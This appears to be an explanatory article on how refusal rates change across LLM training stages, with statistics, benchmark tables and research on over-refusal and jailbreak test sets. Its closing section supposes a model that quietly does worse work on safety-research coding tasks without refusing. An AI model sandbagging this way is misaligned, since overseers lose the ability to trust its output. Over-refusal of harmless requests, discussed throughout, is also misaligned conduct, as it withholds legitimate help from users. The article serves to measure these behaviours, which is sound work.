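| | Tuned refuses | Tuned complies | Tuned does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base refuses | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Base complies | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Base does neither | 48 | 12 | 5 |

The tuned model refused 57 requests that the base model hadn't refused, but the base model had complied with only nine of them. Its answers to the other 48 were unusable.

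McNemar's test checks whether such changes could be due to chance. It reduces the outcome to yes or no and uses only the prompts where the outcome changed. Let b be the number that changed from no to yes, and c the number that changed from yes to no. If tuning had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When b and c differ, the p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

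where n = b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one answer per prompt, this is equivalent to the paired permutation test for words.

For refusals, b is 57 and c is 2, so p is far below 0.001. For compliance, b is 14 and c is 9, so p is 0.40. Tuning clearly made this model refuse more often, but the data don't show whether it made the model more or less likely to help with harmful requests.

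Latif and colleagues used the test to compare the final Think and Instruct models of OLMo 3 on 436 SORRY-Bench prompts. The Think model gave unsafe answers to 33 prompts and the Instruct model to 17. The published p-value of 0.0090 implies that 25 prompts produced an unsafe answer only from the Think model and 9 only from the Instruct model. A standard test that ignored the pairing would have given a p-value of about 0.02.

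### More refusals or better judgement?

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so researchers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) found that SFT on refusals alone pushed models towards refusing everything. Adding helpful examples made them more selective. During one such run, refusals of harmless requests fell from 39.9% to 19.5% between two checkpoints, while refusals of harmful requests stayed above 92%. A study with only harmful prompts would have missed most of this improvement.

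The harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones, or even a crude model will seem to distinguish them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology prompts. Each set has a benign, a borderline and a dual-use prompt (open to both legitimate and harmful use), all with the same task framing. Comparing refusal rates within these sets shows whether a model responds to the risk or just to the topic.

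### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests even before tuning, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and the first Llama model on 100 harmful requests. Measured by phrase matching, the base models' average refusal rate was 48% and the chat versions' was 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the gap between harmful and harmless requests grew from 45 to 87 percentage points. Tuning seems to have made these models more selective, although a test with harmless requests that look harmful might have found more over-refusal.

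The base models' refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up check, Pythia, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain "User" and "Assistant" format. It refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

Chatbots' refusals in pretraining data from after ChatGPT's release may be part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it, because the first Llama model also refused about half of the harmful requests, and its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while many of those from Qwen and Gemma resembled a chatbot's. Ordinary text may teach a model that assistants sometimes decline, and chatbot text may then teach it the usual wording. Filtering unsafe text out of the pretraining data could also contribute.

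Newer base models were trained on more chatbot text. The web pages that Ettinger and colleagues collected for OLMo 3 run to late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Comparing an OLMo 3 base model with its SFT checkpoint will therefore miss any refusals the base model had already learned from chatbot text.

Exposure to this kind of text doesn't guarantee a high refusal rate. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), the base model in an OLMo series hardly ever refused, while the SFT checkpoint and all later ones refused nearly all of the selected harmful prompts. The 48% average is therefore not typical of base models.

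Pretraining text can also affect refusals in a way that shows up only after a later stage. Lu and colleagues made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, about 1% of its pretraining, and then applied the same SFT and DPO to all six. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text made up of harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy refused 88.2%. DPO then reduced these rates by 32 and 24 points, respectively.

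The safety text had little effect when other text followed it, and almost none when the researchers added the same amount after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so it preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement. Still, the experiment shows that the size of DPO's effect can depend on pretraining data even when the SFT checkpoints look the same.

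### Refusals by stage

In the open pipelines, SFT produces most of the refusals, and DPO often removes some. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report by Lambert and colleagues on that pipeline, gives these scores for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8% | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3% | 69.7% | 62.0% |
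| XSTest | 90.4% | 92.4% | 93.3% |

The first three rows are refusal rates for harmful requests. HarmBench uses plain requests, while the other two use jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to comply despite its training. DPO reduced refusals far more on the jailbreaks than on the plain requests. The 70-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, and its Do-Anything-Now score fell from 93.7% to 69.0% at the DPO stage.

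XSTest measures the share of correct decisions on 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The score's rise at DPO could come from fewer over-refusals, but one combined score can't confirm this. A model would score 44% by refusing everything and 56% by refusing nothing. Separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts would show whether over-refusals fell.

For OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, Latif and colleagues report the share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench and on AILuminate, another set of harmful prompts:

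| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, so the Instruct model had two rounds of SFT. Unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 8.9% in the first round and to 3.0% in the second. Unsafe answers became more common during DPO in both lines. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because a second run of the Instruct line's SFT checkpoint with the same settings gave 3.9% on SORRY-Bench instead of 3.0%. The rise from 4.8% to 8.9% on AILuminate is too large to be explained by noise of this size.

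The base model's answers were unsafe 39.0% of the time, but it didn't necessarily refuse the other 61%, since incoherent answers also count as safe. It also received plain text, while the later checkpoints used chat templates. The total change in refusals could therefore be much larger than the fall in unsafe answers.

Results from the RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, show that the base model's score can be misleading. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on precise instructions to 55.7% after training on general chat. The 55.7% rate is higher than the base model's, possibly because training turned some incoherent answers into usable harmful ones.

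Lu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that DPO itself can reduce refusals, because they repeated the training with three seeds. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, and they describe the drop in refusals as a side effect of training for helpfulness. The size of the drop may not carry over to fully trained models. After the same SFT and DPO, a copy pretrained on 4 trillion tokens still refused about 85% of harmful requests, while the early copy with web text refused 57%.

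DPO doesn't always make models less cautious with harmful requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, adding DPO after SFT reduced the refusal rate for harmless requests to 11%, while the models still refused every harmful one. The preference pairs in that study favoured refusals over compliance. In the study of image questions, refusal rates after DPO were 31% and 40% for two InternVL3 models and 89% for a Qwen model. The effect therefore depends on the preference data and the starting model.

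The evidence on RLVR is mixed. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found no significant change in harmful answers across several models and training setups. But when Lu and colleagues rewarded their small models for correct arithmetic, refusals fell by 17 points in the copy with web text and by 6 in the copy with safety text. In Tülu 3's smaller model, RLVR lowered the Do-Anything-Now score by another 7.7 points.

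Refusal rates can also vary between checkpoints late in the same run. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) therefore averages results over five checkpoints near the end of reinforcement learning. Developers usually release only one checkpoint, so a small change in refusal rate after RL may partly depend on when they stopped training.

### Poor work without a refusal

A model can also do a task badly without saying it objects, which neither phrase matching nor a refusal judge would detect. Suppose a training stage made a model do worse work on coding tasks when they were described as safety research, but still accept every task. To detect this, researchers would have to give each checkpoint matched tasks and grade the work itself.
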